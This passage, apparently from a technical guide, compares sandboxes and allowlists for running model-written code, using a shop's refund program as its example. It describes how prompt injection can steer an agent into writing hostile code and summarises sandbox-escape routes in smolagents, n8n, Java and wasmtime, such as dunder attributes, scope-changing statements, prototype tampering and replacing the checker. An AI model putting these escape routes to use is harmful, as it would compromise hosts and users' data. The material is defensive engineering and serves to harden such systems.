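The host uses the same table to list the permitted functions and to carry out calls, so the allowlist can't differ from what a program can actually call, as it can when a host applies the allowlist only at registration. The interpreter also stops completely at each call, so the host can save the paused program in a few kilobytes and resume it later. For example, a refund that needs a manager's approval could wait overnight without keeping anything running.

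Monty's trusted computing base is the interpreter, the host code that exchanges messages with it, and the functions in the table. Monty is written in Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that C allows. But it is young, and its core is largely one person's spare-time work, according to an interview with that person on the podcast Talk Python. V8, by comparison, has been attacked and repaired for many years. There is an open prize for reporting escapes from Monty, and outside testing has begun. In *pydantic-monty investigation* (Willison, 2026), a coding agent examined a release in May and found that unsupported features generally fail with a clear error and don't reach the host.

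The trusted code can grow even in an engine that starts from nothing. Pydantic's *The Python Subset*, which describes an earlier version, lists 13 standard modules and no `eval` or `exec`, the functions that run text as code. Pydantic's *Limitations* now lists 32 modules and both functions. Text run this way gets no more powers than the program that runs it. But every addition is more code that must be correct, and Pydantic has said it will add whatever Python features models try to use.

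Code written for Monty still can't define generator functions, create its own exception types or delete a dictionary entry with `del`. (pysandbox also lacked the last, but only because it had been blocked to fix a security vulnerability.) Monty rejects most unsupported syntax while parsing, before the program runs. It doesn't support third-party packages either, and Pydantic says it probably never will. Instead, the host can wrap a library in a function that the generated program calls. Pydantic did this with Beautiful Soup, a library for searching web pages, which ran in the host.

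Monty originally ran inside the host process. Pydantic later moved it to separate worker processes because some crashes, such as running out of stack space, take down the whole process and can't always be prevented. Version 1.7.0, which Pydantic (2026) released on November 24 and labels stable, always uses worker processes in Python. A worker starts with an empty environment, so it has no access keys. But it still runs on the application's machine with the application's operating-system privileges, which a program that escaped the interpreter would also have.

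### Languages that are small by design

Starlark looks like Python but has no classes, no exception handling and no functions for files or networks. Google designed it for the configuration files of its build tool, Bazel, where the same file has to give the same result on every machine. The host application adds functions to the program's global names, and calling one runs the host's code directly, usually in the same process. The interpreter is much smaller than CPython or V8, but if it crashes, the host may crash too.

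Standard Starlark also has no `while` loop and no recursion, so a function can't call itself, directly or through others. A `for` loop goes through a list whose length is fixed when the loop starts. Every program therefore ends, provided the host's functions do. The Rust implementation allows recursion as an extension, so the developer should check whether it is enabled. The host still needs a limit on running time, because a program that eventually ends can still run for too long. Three nested loops of a million steps each make 10^18 steps, which would take about 300 years at 100 million steps a second.

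The refund program runs in Starlark almost unchanged. The standard allows loops only inside functions, so the model has to wrap the loop in a `def`. Starlark also has no `try`, so a failed `get_price` ends the program. That is an advantage for this task because the model can't write code to work around the failure.

CEL, the Common Expression Language, is smaller still. It also comes from Google, and Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, uses it to check configuration changes. A CEL program is a single expression. It can't assign a variable, define a function or write a loop, though it can filter a list or transform each of its items. If the host fetches the orders and current prices first and passes them in as data, the whole refund decision is:

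```
orders.map(o,
  o.days_old <= 14 && o.price_paid > prices[o.item],
  {"id": o.id, "amount": o.price_paid - prices[o.item]})
```

The expression goes through the orders, keeps those that qualify and returns an order number and an amount for each, but it doesn't issue any refunds. A host can add functions to CEL, but `issue_refund` shouldn't be one of them. CEL lets the evaluator choose which side of an `&&` to evaluate first and skip the other if the first determines the result. Skipping a call is harmless when the function only looks something up, but it means the author of an expression can't rely on a refund being issued.

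### How much start-up time matters

Pydantic has published two sets of start-up times. The first lists 0.004 ms for Monty, which then ran inside the host's process. The current set measures how long it takes to get a clean sandbox and the result of `1 + 1`, and then how long it takes to run ten short commands in that sandbox. Most of these measurements come from one laptop in September 2026. Docker, in the table, runs programs in *containers*, which are processes that the operating system confines to their own view of files and network.

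| Engine | First published | New sandbox now | Ten commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monty | 0.004 ms | 0.8 ms | 0.4 ms |
| Starlark, Rust version | not given | 1.3 ms | not given |
| CPython in wasmtime | not given | 16 ms | 180 ms |
| Docker | 195 ms | 195 ms | 700 ms |
| Remote sandbox service | about 1,000 ms | 1,500 ms | 400 ms |
| Pyodide on a server | 2,800 ms | 2,700 ms | 35 ms |

Pydantic, which makes Monty, produced these figures, and some of its choices favour Monty. Monty's 0.8 ms excludes the 5 ms needed to create its pool of worker processes, while the other engines start from nothing. A developer could also avoid most of the 195 ms for containers by keeping a few unused ones ready, though these would occupy memory. Engines that don't keep variables between commands do worse in the last column because Pydantic reran all the earlier commands each time. This hardly matters for the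 refund program, which runs once. The wasmtime figure applies only if the developer has compiled the module in advance; otherwise, starting takes about 340 ms.

The old figure of 0.004 ms also excluded type checking, an optional step that checks for mismatched values before the program runs. Including it raised the time to 4.8 ms, which is still too short for a user to notice.

Start-up time rarely matters when choosing an engine to run a single program, because the model takes much longer to write the code. Pydantic's weather comparison took 9.1 seconds with a program. A Docker start would add about 2% to that, and a Pyodide start about 30%. At 10,000 programs a day, Docker's start-up time totals 33 minutes across the day, and Monty's totals 8 seconds. The difference matters more for a service that runs millions of programs a day, or for an agent that runs dozens of small programs in a row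 while somebody waits.

### Three questions that settle the choice

A developer can choose among these engines by asking whether the task needs third-party libraries, whether mutually distrustful users share a machine, and how small the language can be. The library question comes first because it rules out the most engines. Starlark, CEL and Monty can't load third-party libraries.

Often the program needs only one result from a library, and the host can supply that through a function. If the program must use the library directly, as in open-ended data analysis, the developer needs a full language with a boundary outside it. JavaScript libraries can run in an isolate, and pure Python ones in CPython on WebAssembly. Python libraries with C code usually need a container or a virtual machine. Restricted CPython inside the host's process supports every library, but it should not be the only boundary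 around a program that strangers can influence.

If a program escapes, it can harm whoever shares the machine. A program that escapes Starlark ends up in the application's own process, one that escapes Monty ends up in a worker process on the same machine, and one that escapes a remote service's sandbox ends up on the provider's machine. When users don't trust each other, one user's program should never run in a process that later handles another's data. Monty reuses each worker for 1,000 sessions by default, but Pydantic advises setting this to one in such cases. An isolate platform that puts many customers in one process needs layers of protection like Cloudflare's, which few companies could maintain themselves.

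This applies to the shop even though its customers only send messages, because prompt injection makes a hostile customer in effect a hostile programmer.

Of the remaining engines, the one with the smallest language that can express the task is usually the best choice, since it leaves the least code to trust and the fewest features to misuse. But the model also has to write that language well. Models are trained on far more Python and JavaScript than CEL, and every program the engine rejects requires another call to the model. A developer can measure this by collecting a hundred typical tasks and counting how many the model gets right in each candidate language.

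The refund program needs no libraries, and its users distrust each other. If the program only proposes refunds and a separate call pays them, as OpenAI recommends, CEL is enough, and the generated code needs no access to functions that move money. If the shop wants the program to call `issue_refund` itself, the choice is between Starlark and Monty. Starlark is the smaller language and guarantees that programs terminate, but the developer has to build a separate process to run it in. Monty comes with a separate process and runs the Python that the model already writes, so it is the more practical choice for a small team, provided that every customer gets a fresh worker and the team turns on the time and memory limits, which are off by default.

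## Writing the list of permitted names, syntax and imports

Starlark and Monty determine much of the list in advance, because a program can't use features its language lacks. A developer who embeds a larger language, or wants to restrict a small one further, has to write the rest of the list and make sure the engine applies it before any code runs.

### Parse, check, resolve, run

An enforcing engine handles a program in four steps. In pseudocode, with Python's own names for the parts of a syntax tree, they look like this:

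```
syntax = {Module, For, If, Assign, Expr, Call, Name, Constant,
          Subscript, BinOp, Sub, BoolOp, And, Compare, LtE, Gt}
table  = {find_orders, get_price, issue_refund}   # from the host

run(source):
    tree = parse(source)            # text becomes data, nothing runs
    for node in tree:
        if type(node) not in syntax: refuse
    for name in free_names(tree):
        if name not in table: refuse
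    execute(tree, table)
```

The set `syntax` lists the constructs a program may contain, and `table` holds the host functions it may call. A *free name* is a name the program uses without assigning it a value.

The refund program parses into 38 nodes of 16 types, not counting the markers Python uses to distinguish reading a variable from writing it. Its first line becomes a `For` node containing a `Call`, which contains the name `find_orders` and the constant `"C-1042"`. All 16 types are in `syntax`, so the program passes the check. The program uses five names and assigns two of them, `order` and `drop`. The other three are free, and the engine finds them all in the table. The engine executes the tree and calls the shop's order database only after these checks.

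Small changes to the program would make the engine refuse it before it pays any refunds. An `import` statement adds an `Import` node, which isn't in `syntax`. Writing `order.cancel()` adds an `Attribute` node, which isn't there either. A call to `close_account` passes the syntax check, because it has the same kinds of nodes as a call to `get_price`, but the name isn't in the table.

The procedure works only if parsing is harmless, which is not the case in Groovy, a scripting language for the Java platform. According to the documentation for Apache Groovy's *SecureASTCustomizer*, compiling Groovy source is itself code execution, because some annotations and other compile-time features run before any check of the syntax tree. A host that accepts Groovy from a model therefore has to isolate the compiler as well.

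The engine should also execute the tree it checked, rather than pass the original text to a second parser that might parse it differently.

The table of permitted names must remain in use during execution, so that any name missed in the search for free names still has no binding. CPython adds all its built-in functions to any table that has no entry for them, so the table needs its own entry. The ready-made table in RestrictedPython's *Policies & builtins* has one, containing a reduced set.

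Engines that look up names only during execution, such as Monty, protect the accounts just as well but may stop a program after it has paid some refunds.

### Five lists to write

The pseudocode has two lists, but a designer has at least five kinds of things to decide about.

| List | Refund program | Refused, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | `find_orders`, `get_price`, `issue_refund` | `close_account`, `open`, `print` |
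| Keywords and operators | `for`, `if`, `and`, `=`, `-`, `<=`, `>` | `while`, `def`, `class`, `**` |
| Attributes and methods | none | `order.cancel()` |
| Importable modules | none | `os`, `math` |
| Constants | text and numbers | raw bytes, complex numbers |

Operators need their own entries because Python uses the same `BinOp` node for subtraction and exponentiation, with only the attached operator differing. The refund program needs only subtraction, and a single line of nested exponentiation can exhaust a machine's memory without any loop.

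The list of attributes and methods can stay empty because `find_orders` returns each order as a dictionary, so the program writes `order["id"]`. If the function returned order objects, the program would write `order.id`, and the designer would have to permit attribute access and list the allowed attributes. Monty has a wrapper for this purpose, which exposes nothing by default. In Pydantic's example, the program can read an account's `owner` and `balance` and call `withdraw`, but not `close`. If a permitted method returns another object, the call fails unless the host has chosen a policy for that object too. Returning plain data is simpler and removes most opportunities for reflection.

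A list of permitted constants can rule out whole kinds of programs. Apache Groovy's example is a calculator that accepts only numeric constants. Without text constants, a program can't specify a file or a customer by name. The shop needs text constants for customer numbers, but its engine could cap their length.

One list can't replace another. Apache Commons' *Interface JexlPermissions* documents the access rules of JEXL, a small expression language for Java applications. Denying the method `equals` in JEXL leaves the operator `==` working, according to a comment in Apache Commons' source code. Similarly, a host that switches off method calls still permits function calls. This is convenient for the shop, which wants to offer only its three host functions.

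### What it costs to leave a construct out

Two published systems for generated Python illustrate the choices. *STELP* (Shinde, Wadhwa et al., 2026) describes an engine built at the bank Capital One that checks a program's syntax tree and then executes it node by node. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about medicines by writing a short program for each database it consults.

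Removing `while` gets rid of the easiest way to write an endless loop. It also makes it harder to write programs that must repeat something an unknown number of times, such as fetching pages of results until none are left. The host can usually provide a function that returns all the pages. DrugClaw bans `while`. STELP allows it but rejects the literal `while True` and stops any loop after a set number of rounds. Removing `for` as well would be too strict for the shop, because the number of orders a customer has isn't known when the model writes the code.

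Function definitions also affect termination, because a function can call itself. DrugClaw bans `lambda`, Python's notation for small unnamed functions, but not the ordinary `def`, so its programs can still recurse forever and the system needs a timeout. Banning `def` is awkward for a model that has learned from ordinary Python to wrap its work in functions. Banning `lambda` is less of a problem and mostly affects programs that sort a list by a computed value.

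A ban on definitions also adds little where the engine checks every call as it happens. The version of safepyrun built on RestrictedPython, documented in *safepython*, lets programs define functions and classes but still catches a forbidden file deletion inside them.

Classes are easier to give up, because short scripts rarely need them. A program that can define a class can decide what happens when something compares or prints one of its objects. Suppose `issue_refund` runs in the same process as the program and compares the requested amount with the price paid. If the program passes an object of its own class as the amount, the comparison may run the program's code during the host's check. Without classes, the host receives only values of a few known types. Neither STELP's configuration nor DrugClaw permits classes.

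`eval` and `exec` run code that didn't exist when the engine checked the tree, so an engine that relies on that check has to refuse them. The refund program doesn't need either function. Monty can support both because its safety doesn't depend on a syntax check.

Banning constructs one at a time also permits any construct added to the language later, until someone bans it. RestrictedPython refuses every kind of node for which its developers haven't written an explicit rule, so it blocks a new language element until somebody reviews it, as its *API overview* explains. For syntax, DrugClaw instead bans nine node types (`while`, `with`, classes, `lambda`, three asynchronous constructs and two ways to change variables outside the current function) and allows the rest. Python 3.10 added a `match` statement, which isn't among the nine, so DrugClaw permits it, although perhaps nobody decided that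 it should. STELP's list of permitted constructs doesn't include `match`.

### How Rhai, Groovy and JEXL express the list

Rhai, a scripting language for applications written in Rust, has the simplest mechanism. The host names a keyword or operator, and the parser stops recognising it. Rhai's *Disable Certain Keywords and/or Operators* gives an example that disables `if` and `+=`. Any script containing either then fails to compile, while other operators still work. Another option restricts scripts to single expressions, which brings the language close to CEL. Disabling symbols is a convenient way to remove `while` from an otherwise suitable language, but it is a denylist, so the developer should review it whenever Rhai adds a keyword.

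Groovy offers finer control. Its customizer has separate lists for imports, operators, statements, expressions, types of constants and *receivers* (the classes on which a program may call methods). The developer supplies either an allowlist or a denylist for each, and if there is neither, everything passes. Apache Groovy recommends allowlists for the same reason that RestrictedPython rejects unknown nodes. Denylists can also miss subtypes, because the checker matches node types exactly. For example, banning closures doesn't ban lambdas, even though Groovy represents a lambda as a special case of a closure (both are unnamed functions).

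Apache Groovy's stated limits are more important than the lists. The customizer doesn't visit all the code. Its import rules apply to `import` statements, so they miss classes referred to by their full names. An optional check catches some of these references, but only in the code that the customizer visits. Apache Groovy's older documentation presented the feature as a way of "securing source code", whereas the current text calls it "not a sandbox and not a security boundary" and advises running partly trusted scripts in a separate process or container. A developer who learned about the feature from an old tutorial could easily overestimate the protection it provides.

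JEXL splits the job into two parts, one of which controls syntax. Apache Commons' *Class JexlFeatures* lists switches for loops, lambdas, method calls, assignments, object creation, imports and other syntax. A program that uses a disabled construct fails during parsing. The developer can start with every feature on or with none. For the refund program, the developer would start with none and then turn on local variables, loops and scripts of more than one statement.

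The other half is *permissions*, which determine the Java classes, methods and fields that a script can see. JEXL offers ready-made sets. `RESTRICTED` exposes a broad part of Java's standard library with dangerous members removed, `SECURE` exposes little more than numbers, text and collections, and `NONE` exposes nothing. Apache Commons says that neither `RESTRICTED` nor `SECURE` is sufficient on its own for untrusted scripts, and recommends building a tailored list on top of `NONE`. JEXL can log every allow or deny decision, so a developer can run typical scripts and see which elements those scripts need.

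Starting with an empty list is also easier than tightening a permissive one later. JEXL used to expose almost everything by default. Apache's *JEXL 381*, the proposal to restrict it, predicted that the change would break many scripts that depended on the old behaviour.

### The check must see the object

What a name refers to depends on the program, so a check that only matches names can reject harmless code and miss calls it should catch. A harmless program might store the shop's unshipped orders in a variable named `open`, which is also the name of Python's function for opening files, and a check that bans that name would reject the program. A program can also assign `pay = issue_refund` and then call `pay`. If the host counts refunds by looking for calls to `issue_refund` by name, it will miss this one.

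Methods are harder to whitelist because unrelated classes can share method names. Calling `close` on a finished report may be routine, but calling it on a customer's account would do serious damage. A list that permits `close` by name alone permits both. The engine has to identify the object, determine its class, and look up the class and method together.

Groovy's customizer checks receivers against its list too early, before the compiler infers types, so it can use only the types stated in the source. If a program doesn't state a variable's type, the customizer treats the variable as `Object`, the most general type in Java. A denylist that names a dangerous class then doesn't match, and the call passes. An allowlist is safer because it refuses the call unless `Object` is on the list, but it refuses harmless calls on such variables too.

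JEXL checks permissions after it has resolved an expression to an actual class, constructor, method or field, so the check applies however the script got there. Permitting a general type does not make its subtypes visible. A class from another library may behave like a permitted collection and still have methods of its own that nobody has reviewed. JEXL's textual rules do not distinguish between overloads of a method, so all of them share one permission.

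The November 2026 release of safepyrun goes further and checks the operation. *safepyrun 0.2.11* (Howard, 2026) describes replacing the tool's earlier approach with audit events, which CPython raises when code writes a file, starts a program or opens a connection. The tool refuses the operation unless it falls within an approved directory or happens inside a function the developer has registered. Developers register the function or class itself, not text. Howard says the tool won't stop a determined adversary and is meant for a model that is "well-meaning but occasionally clumsy", so the shop, which faces prompt injection through its customers, would still need a stronger boundary.

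### An allowed module brings in everything it exposes

A single list entry that permits importing a module gives code access to every function the module offers, including those that future versions add. In Python, it can also give access to other modules, because a module keeps the modules it has imported as attributes. Hugging Face's *smolagents documentation* warns that seemingly innocuous packages such as `random` can give access to harmful submodules.

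Approved modules have caused security flaws. GitLab's *Advisory Database* records one in smolagents that could let an attacker run arbitrary code on the host using approved modules and functions. Hugging Face fixed it in version 1.17.0. One of RestrictedPython's ready-made lists includes the modules `math`, `random` and `string`. Most developers would approve `string` without checking it closely, but RestrictedPython has had to fix an information leak involving it.

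Making a general-purpose library safe takes a lot of work, as the exceptions in JEXL's `RESTRICTED` set show. The package `java.util` contains lists and maps, which almost every script needs, but it also contains classes that read files and load other code. JEXL permits the package and removes those classes individually. Even Java's class for whole numbers has a method that reads the system's settings, so JEXL removes that method too. Apache Commons names every permitted package individually, because a wildcard would also cover subpackages, including any that a later version of Java adds.

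The safest import policy is therefore to allow no imports and put the few useful functions directly into the table. If a program has to round an amount, the host can supply `round` without a mathematics module. For smolagents, NCC Group's *Autonomous AI Agents* similarly recommends narrow tools for services and databases over a longer list of authorised imports.

Models often write `import math` out of habit, and refusing these programs wastes calls to the model. Monty instead lets the host decide what an import returns. The host supplies a mapping from module names to contents, and the interpreter never uses the host's own import system. A developer can make `import math` return only two rounding functions, for example. If the mapping has no entry for a module, Monty looks for a file in the directories the host has opened to the program and runs it with no more powers than the program already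 has. If there is no such file, the import fails.

### STELP's list under test

STELP is a useful test of this approach because Shinde and colleagues published both its list and its results. The configuration permits 18 kinds of expression and about a dozen kinds of statement, including assignments, conditionals, `for` and `while` loops, function definitions, `try` and imports. It allows 25 built-in functions, such as `len`, `sum`, `sorted` and `print`, and eight standard modules: `collections`, `copy`, `hashlib`, `math`, `random`, `re`, `string` and `typing`. It also limits a program to 200 milliseconds of running time, 100,000 iterations per loop, five levels of nested loops and 20 levels of function calls.

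For the safety test, Shinde and colleagues started with the correct solutions to the 164 short programming problems in HumanEval, a standard benchmark. They had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model insert one of 12 kinds of weakness into the solutions, including infinite loops, file access and execution of downloaded text. Human reviewers removed failed attempts, leaving 470 unsafe programs.

STELP blocked all 470 unsafe programs and ran 98.1% of the safe ones correctly. CodeShield, Meta's scanner for insecure code, blocked 68% of the unsafe programs and passed 93% of the safe ones. CodeShield looks for known bad patterns, and Shinde and colleagues say it covers only two of the 12 kinds of weakness, so it was a weak baseline. The comparison still illustrates how the two kinds of list differ. CodeShield missed about 150 unsafe programs because they matched none of its patterns. STELP could refuse any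 function missing from its permitted list without having a pattern for the weakness involved.

Most of the blocking came from the list of functions:

| Reason STELP stopped the program | Programs |
|---|---|
| Unlisted function | 311 |
| Literal `while True` | 70 |
| Limit on time, nesting or call depth | 32 |
| Ordinary error, such as a missing dictionary key | 30 |
| Unlisted module | 22 |
| Unlisted syntax | 5 |

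The 30 ordinary errors would probably have stopped the same programs in standard Python, so they are weak evidence about STELP. Only five programs failed on syntax, which suggests that a permissive grammar did little harm in this test, provided the list of functions was short. This doesn't show that the grammar is safe against an attacker, because Llama wrote the unsafe programs to illustrate common weaknesses, not to get around this list, which permits attribute access together with `random` and `string`.

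The 98.1% is also optimistic, because Shinde and colleagues measured the configuration on the same safe programs they used to build it. They had looked for the smallest set of permissions that would let those programs run. A developer can copy this method, but should write the list from half of the sample tasks and count refusals on the other half.

To test correctness, they ran 361 programs from another collection, chosen to fit the configuration, and every program gave the same output as in standard Python. They also timed 262 programs, running each 30 times. STELP added a median of 0.19 ms and a mean of 4.93 ms, with a worst case of 520 ms. The mean is much higher than the median because a few programs slowed down a great deal. Loops are a likely cause, since an engine that walks the tree repeats its checks on every iteration. The refund program loops over only a handful of orders, so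 its delay would be too small to notice.

When STELP blocks a program, a second model turns the error into plain advice and the model that wrote the program tries again. With Llama models in both roles, 90.2% of programs passed in under two retries, while about 8% needed more than ten. This test is easier than real use in that the weaknesses were added to working solutions, so the model could often repair a program by removing the weakness. A program that needs an unlisted function can't be repaired so easily.

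STELP also automatically retries failed calls to host functions, waiting longer each time. This is sensible for `get_price`, but retrying `issue_refund` could refund a customer twice unless the function prevents duplicates.

### How often a short list gets in the way

DrugClaw's list is shorter than STELP's in most respects. It bans the nine kinds of syntax and permits four modules (`json`, `math`, `re` and `statistics`) and about two dozen built-in names. The program reaches its database through a stand-in object that blocks the usual routes for reflection. If the engine rejects the program or the program fails, DrugClaw makes a fixed retrieval call instead, so the user still gets data, though it may be less well filtered.

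Wang and colleagues report that validation rejected fewer than 1% of the generated programs and that fewer than 0.5% of database calls timed out. The tasks suit a short list unusually well, because each program queries one known database and the model is given the signature of the function it has to call. The rejection figure may also leave out programs that used an unlisted built-in, since DrugClaw blocks some of these only at runtime. The refund program is about as narrow as a DrugClaw query, so a similar rate is plausible for the shop. At 10,000 programs a day, that would still mean up to 100 refusals daily, so the shop needs a fallback that serves the same purpose as DrugClaw's fixed call, such as handing the request to a member of staff.

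## Closing indirect routes to unlisted functions

Suppose `find_orders` returned order objects instead of dictionaries, and each object kept a reference to the database connection that loaded it. In standard Python, a program that holds an order can read its attributes, so it could get the connection and use it to fetch every customer's orders. It could do this even though the connection isn't on any of the shop's lists and the engine enforces those lists.

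### What a program can reach

An allowlist determines only S, the set of objects that the host puts in the table when a program starts. Let f(x) be everything the language lets the program obtain from an object x by reading it, calling it or causing an error with it. The program can use everything in R, the smallest set that contains S and also contains f(x) for every x in R. The language and the host functions determine f. An unlisted function is out of reach only if it is outside R.

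Miller's thesis *Robust Composition* names four legitimate ways to get a reference. The refund program holds its three functions by *initial conditions*, because the host supplied them at the start. It gets orders by *introduction*, when a function it already holds returns them. If it creates a list, it holds that list by *parenthood*, and if it defines a function, that function gets the variables around it by *endowment*. A language is *capability-safe* when code can get references only in these four ways.

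Closing indirect routes to unlisted functions requires an engine to guarantee five things: programs can't forge references, private state stays private, programs can't alter the built-in objects, programs can't reach the checker, and the engine's memory is safe. Ordinary languages have features that threaten each of these guarantees.

### Forged references

A program in C can treat a number as a memory address and so refer to anything in its process. Most scripting languages don't allow this, but many have functions that rebuild objects from stored data. *Retaining Sandbox Containment Despite Bugs in Privileged Memory-Safe Code* (Cappos, Dadgar and colleagues, 2010) describes a bug in Java 1.4.2 in which rebuilding a stored calendar could produce an object of a broader type than intended. An attacker could use it to install a new security policy and keep every privilege permanently. The fix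 is to leave such functions out of the whitelist and have the host turn stored data into plain text, numbers and lists.

Scope-changing statements cause a related problem. JavaScript's `with` statement makes an object's properties usable as ordinary names inside a block, so a checker that has already resolved each name may be wrong about what it refers to. The workflow platform n8n runs small JavaScript expressions written by its users, and its checks did not cover `with`. According to SC Media's *Two n8n sandbox escape vulnerabilities allow RCE*, users could escape the sandbox through this gap (CVE-2026-1470) until n8n fixed it in versions 1.123.17, 2.4.5 and 2.5.1. The simplest general fix is to reject the statement, as JavaScript's strict mode does.

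### Private state that leaks

Objects hold references for internal use, such as the connection inside the order. Python doesn't enforce privacy, since a leading underscore is only a convention for marking attributes that outside code should leave alone. Python also uses special attributes, whose names begin and end with two underscores, to link objects to their classes and functions to their global variables.

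OSV's *Sandbox escape in smolagents Local Python execution environment via dunder attributes* (2025) records that the agent library smolagents didn't fully check these special attributes (CVE-2025-9959). Hugging Face fixed the flaw in version 1.21.0. To exploit it, an attacker had to use prompt injection to get the agent to write a suitable program. The flaw became public about five weeks after the one involving approved modules and functions (CVE-2025-5120), which OSV's *Sandbox Escape Vulnerability in huggingface/smolagents* (2025) lists as fixed in 1.17.0. smolagents already combined static and dynamic checks at that time. An engine can close both kinds of route by refusing every attribute not on a list for the object's type, including the attributes of modules.

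Two other features can read attributes without an attribute node in the program's syntax tree. A Python formatting template can name attributes of the value it inserts, but the syntax tree stores the template as a text constant. Since Python 3.10, the error object for a missing attribute has also stored the object involved in one of its own attributes. n8n's Python checker did not account for this addition, and a program could escape by combining error handling with string formatting (CVE-2026-0863). n8n fixed the flaw in versions 1.123.14, 2.3.5 and 2.4.2. It became public more than four years after Python 3.10 was released in 2021. The leak that RestrictedPython fixed in its `string` module involved the same error attribute.

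A host can close the formatting route by applying its attribute rules there too, or by offering a formatting function that accepts only text and numbers. For errors, the engine can give the program the error's type and message as plain text and withhold the error object. The refund program needs neither feature.

A language that enforces privacy makes this easier, but programmers still have to mark each private member correctly. Cappos and colleagues found about 1,800 calls in Java 1.6 to native code, which can do things that Java code can't, spread over some 500 objects. About 350 of these objects used private visibility to hide at least one such call.

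### Built-ins that a program can change

In JavaScript, a value inherits methods through a link to another object, its *prototype*, and all arrays in a program normally share one prototype. These links can lead from a harmless value to objects that the whole process uses. If a program can also write to those objects, it can change how the host's own code behaves. For example, it might replace the method that searches an array. A host that used this method to check whether a customer was on a list would then get whatever answer the replacement returned.

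n8n's older expression engine had a flaw of this type (CVE-2026-86083). It relied on a shared built-in function when it generated code, and a program could replace that function and so insert text into code that ran later, according to Lutra Security's *n8n* (2026). n8n fixed this in 1.123.76, 2.37.7 and 2.38.2. The general repair is to *freeze* the built-ins, so that any attempt to change them fails, or to give each program its own copies in separate memory.

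### A checker within the program's reach

A program may be able to find a checker that runs in its own memory. In n8n, an expression could define something with the same name as the checking function, and the engine then called that instead (CVE-2026-86076). Lutra Security's *n8n* (2026) lists the same three versions as fixed. An engine can prevent this replacement by holding its own reference to the checker, so that the program's definitions can't change which function runs.

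A program can also get past a checker by passing it an unexpected type of value. Staicu (2026), who found one form of CVE-2026-25049, explains that n8n's check on property names relied on every name being a string. A TypeScript annotation declared the name to be a string, but the compiler enforces annotations only in n8n's own code, and they have no effect at run time, when an attacker supplies the value. The general fix is to convert the name to a string once and use that same string for both the check and the lookup.

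The same precaution applies to arguments. If the program can still change an amount after `issue_refund` has compared it with the price paid, it can pass the check with one amount and refund another. Repy, the restricted form of Python that Cappos and colleagues built, therefore copies every changeable argument and return value that crosses the boundary. For each function, a *contract* also lists the argument types, the return type and the permitted errors. A contract for `get_price` would allow one string as the argument and one number as the return value. Repy stops the program if a call doesn't match its contract.

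### Memory safety

The measures described so far assume that the engine follows the language definition. If a bug lets a program write outside its own memory, the program may overwrite references and bypass the rules about names and attributes. The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) reports two critical flaws in wasmtime's compiler, fixed in October 2026, that could let a hostile module escape. One of them affected only ARM64 processors. A short import list does not protect against such flaws. Even Monty, which is written in Rust, has had a memory flaw. The developer therefore has to install patches quickly and put a second boundary around the engine.

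### The n8n fixes in order

n8n is the best-documented example of an attempt to secure a full language with a checker in front of it. Its users write expressions that insert data into a workflow, such as a customer's email address. The older engine parsed each expression and rewrote its free names so that they referred to the workflow's data instead of Node.js, the JavaScript runtime on the server. It also blocked property names known to be dangerous. Then it ran the result inside the server process. An attacker needed an account with permission to edit workflows, but a successful escape could expose the key to all the credentials stored in n8n, according to The Hacker News (2026).

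| Made public | Flaw | What the checks had missed | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 19, 2025 | CVE-2025-68613 | A way from an expression to the server's runtime | 1.120.4, 1.121.1, 1.122.0 |
| January 18, 2026 | CVE-2026-0863 | Error objects and string formatting (Python) | 1.123.14, 2.3.5, 2.4.2 |
| January 27, 2026 | CVE-2026-1470 | A scope-changing statement | 1.123.17, 2.4.5, 2.5.1 |
| February 4, 2026 | CVE-2026-25049 | Other ways to write and read property names | 1.123.17, 2.5.2 |
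| February 2026 | CVE-2026-27577 | A global object that the rewriter left unchanged | 1.123.22, 2.9.3, 2.10.1 |
| July 22, 2026 | CVE-2026-65591 | Property names computed at run time | 1.123.64, 2.29.8, 2.30.1 |
| July 22, 2026 | CVE-2026-72765 | Names in the bodies of arrow functions | 2.31.5, 2.32.1 |

GCVE's *n8n Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Expression Injection* (2025) shows that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists the first of these among flaws that attackers have exploited.

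The bypasses that followed the December fix are the clearest evidence that later flaws used constructs earlier repairs had missed. In *n8n RCE(s)*, the researcher fatihhcelik first got past the new check by writing a property name in backticks, the quotation marks JavaScript uses for text templates. n8n's next repair had a logic error, so the same method worked again. After n8n blocked that method, destructuring, a shorthand that copies properties into variables, still worked. OSV (2026) dates the resulting record, CVE-2026-25049, to February 4.

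Within three weeks of that, n8n had to release another repair. Corgea's *n8n* describes CVE-2026-27577 as covering "additional exploits" found since the December flaw. The firm Security Joes probed this repair and found CVE-2026-72765. The rewriter's rule for arrow functions, a short notation for small functions, did nothing, so n8n added a working one. SecurityWeek's *Critical N8n Sandbox Escape Could Lead to Server Compromise* had already named arrow functions in its report on CVE-2026-25049, an earlier flaw in the series. The other July flaw, described in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65591* (2026), was in the code that handles computed property names, which n8n had written to catch such cases.

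Not every flaw in the table bypassed the fix for the one before it. Version 1.123.17 fixed both CVE-2026-1470 and CVE-2026-25049 in the older release line, so in that line neither flaw bypassed the fix for the other. CVE-2026-0863 concerned a separate checker for Python. A first published flaw also attracts researchers, so the seven records in about seven months partly reflect how many people were looking.

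n8n's property check was also a denylist, and a list of permitted properties would probably have stopped some of these escapes. It would not have stopped all of them. For ordinary names, n8n did have a closed set, the workflow's data, and CVE-2026-72765 got around it because one unrewritten name still led to the real Node.js object. If that object had not been in the engine's scope at all, forgetting to rewrite the name would have caused an error and nothing worse.

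### n8n's new engine

n8n has since changed its engine in this direction. According to n8n's *Expression engine*, the server runs expressions in a V8 isolate by default from version 2.35.0, which n8n's *Release notes* date to August 11, 2026. The isolate offers no Node.js functions, so an expression that gets past the checks finds far less to use. Socket's *@n8n/expression-runtime*, a copy of n8n's description of the new engine, shows that n8n kept the old syntax checks as an extra layer. It also set limits of 128 MB of memory and five seconds for each expression.

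The flaw in which a program replaced a shared built-in doesn't affect the new engine. But the isolate still has to exchange data with the server, which sends array elements only when an expression reads them. In July 2026, before the isolate became the default, n8n fixed a flaw in this mechanism that gave a program a reference to one of the server's own built-ins. GitLab's *n8n* (2026) rates the effect as denial of service, meaning an attacker could disrupt the server. This is much less serious than being able to run commands on the server, though it comes from the same kind of leaked reference. Passing complete copies of plain data would be slower for large workflows but would leave fewer references that could leak.

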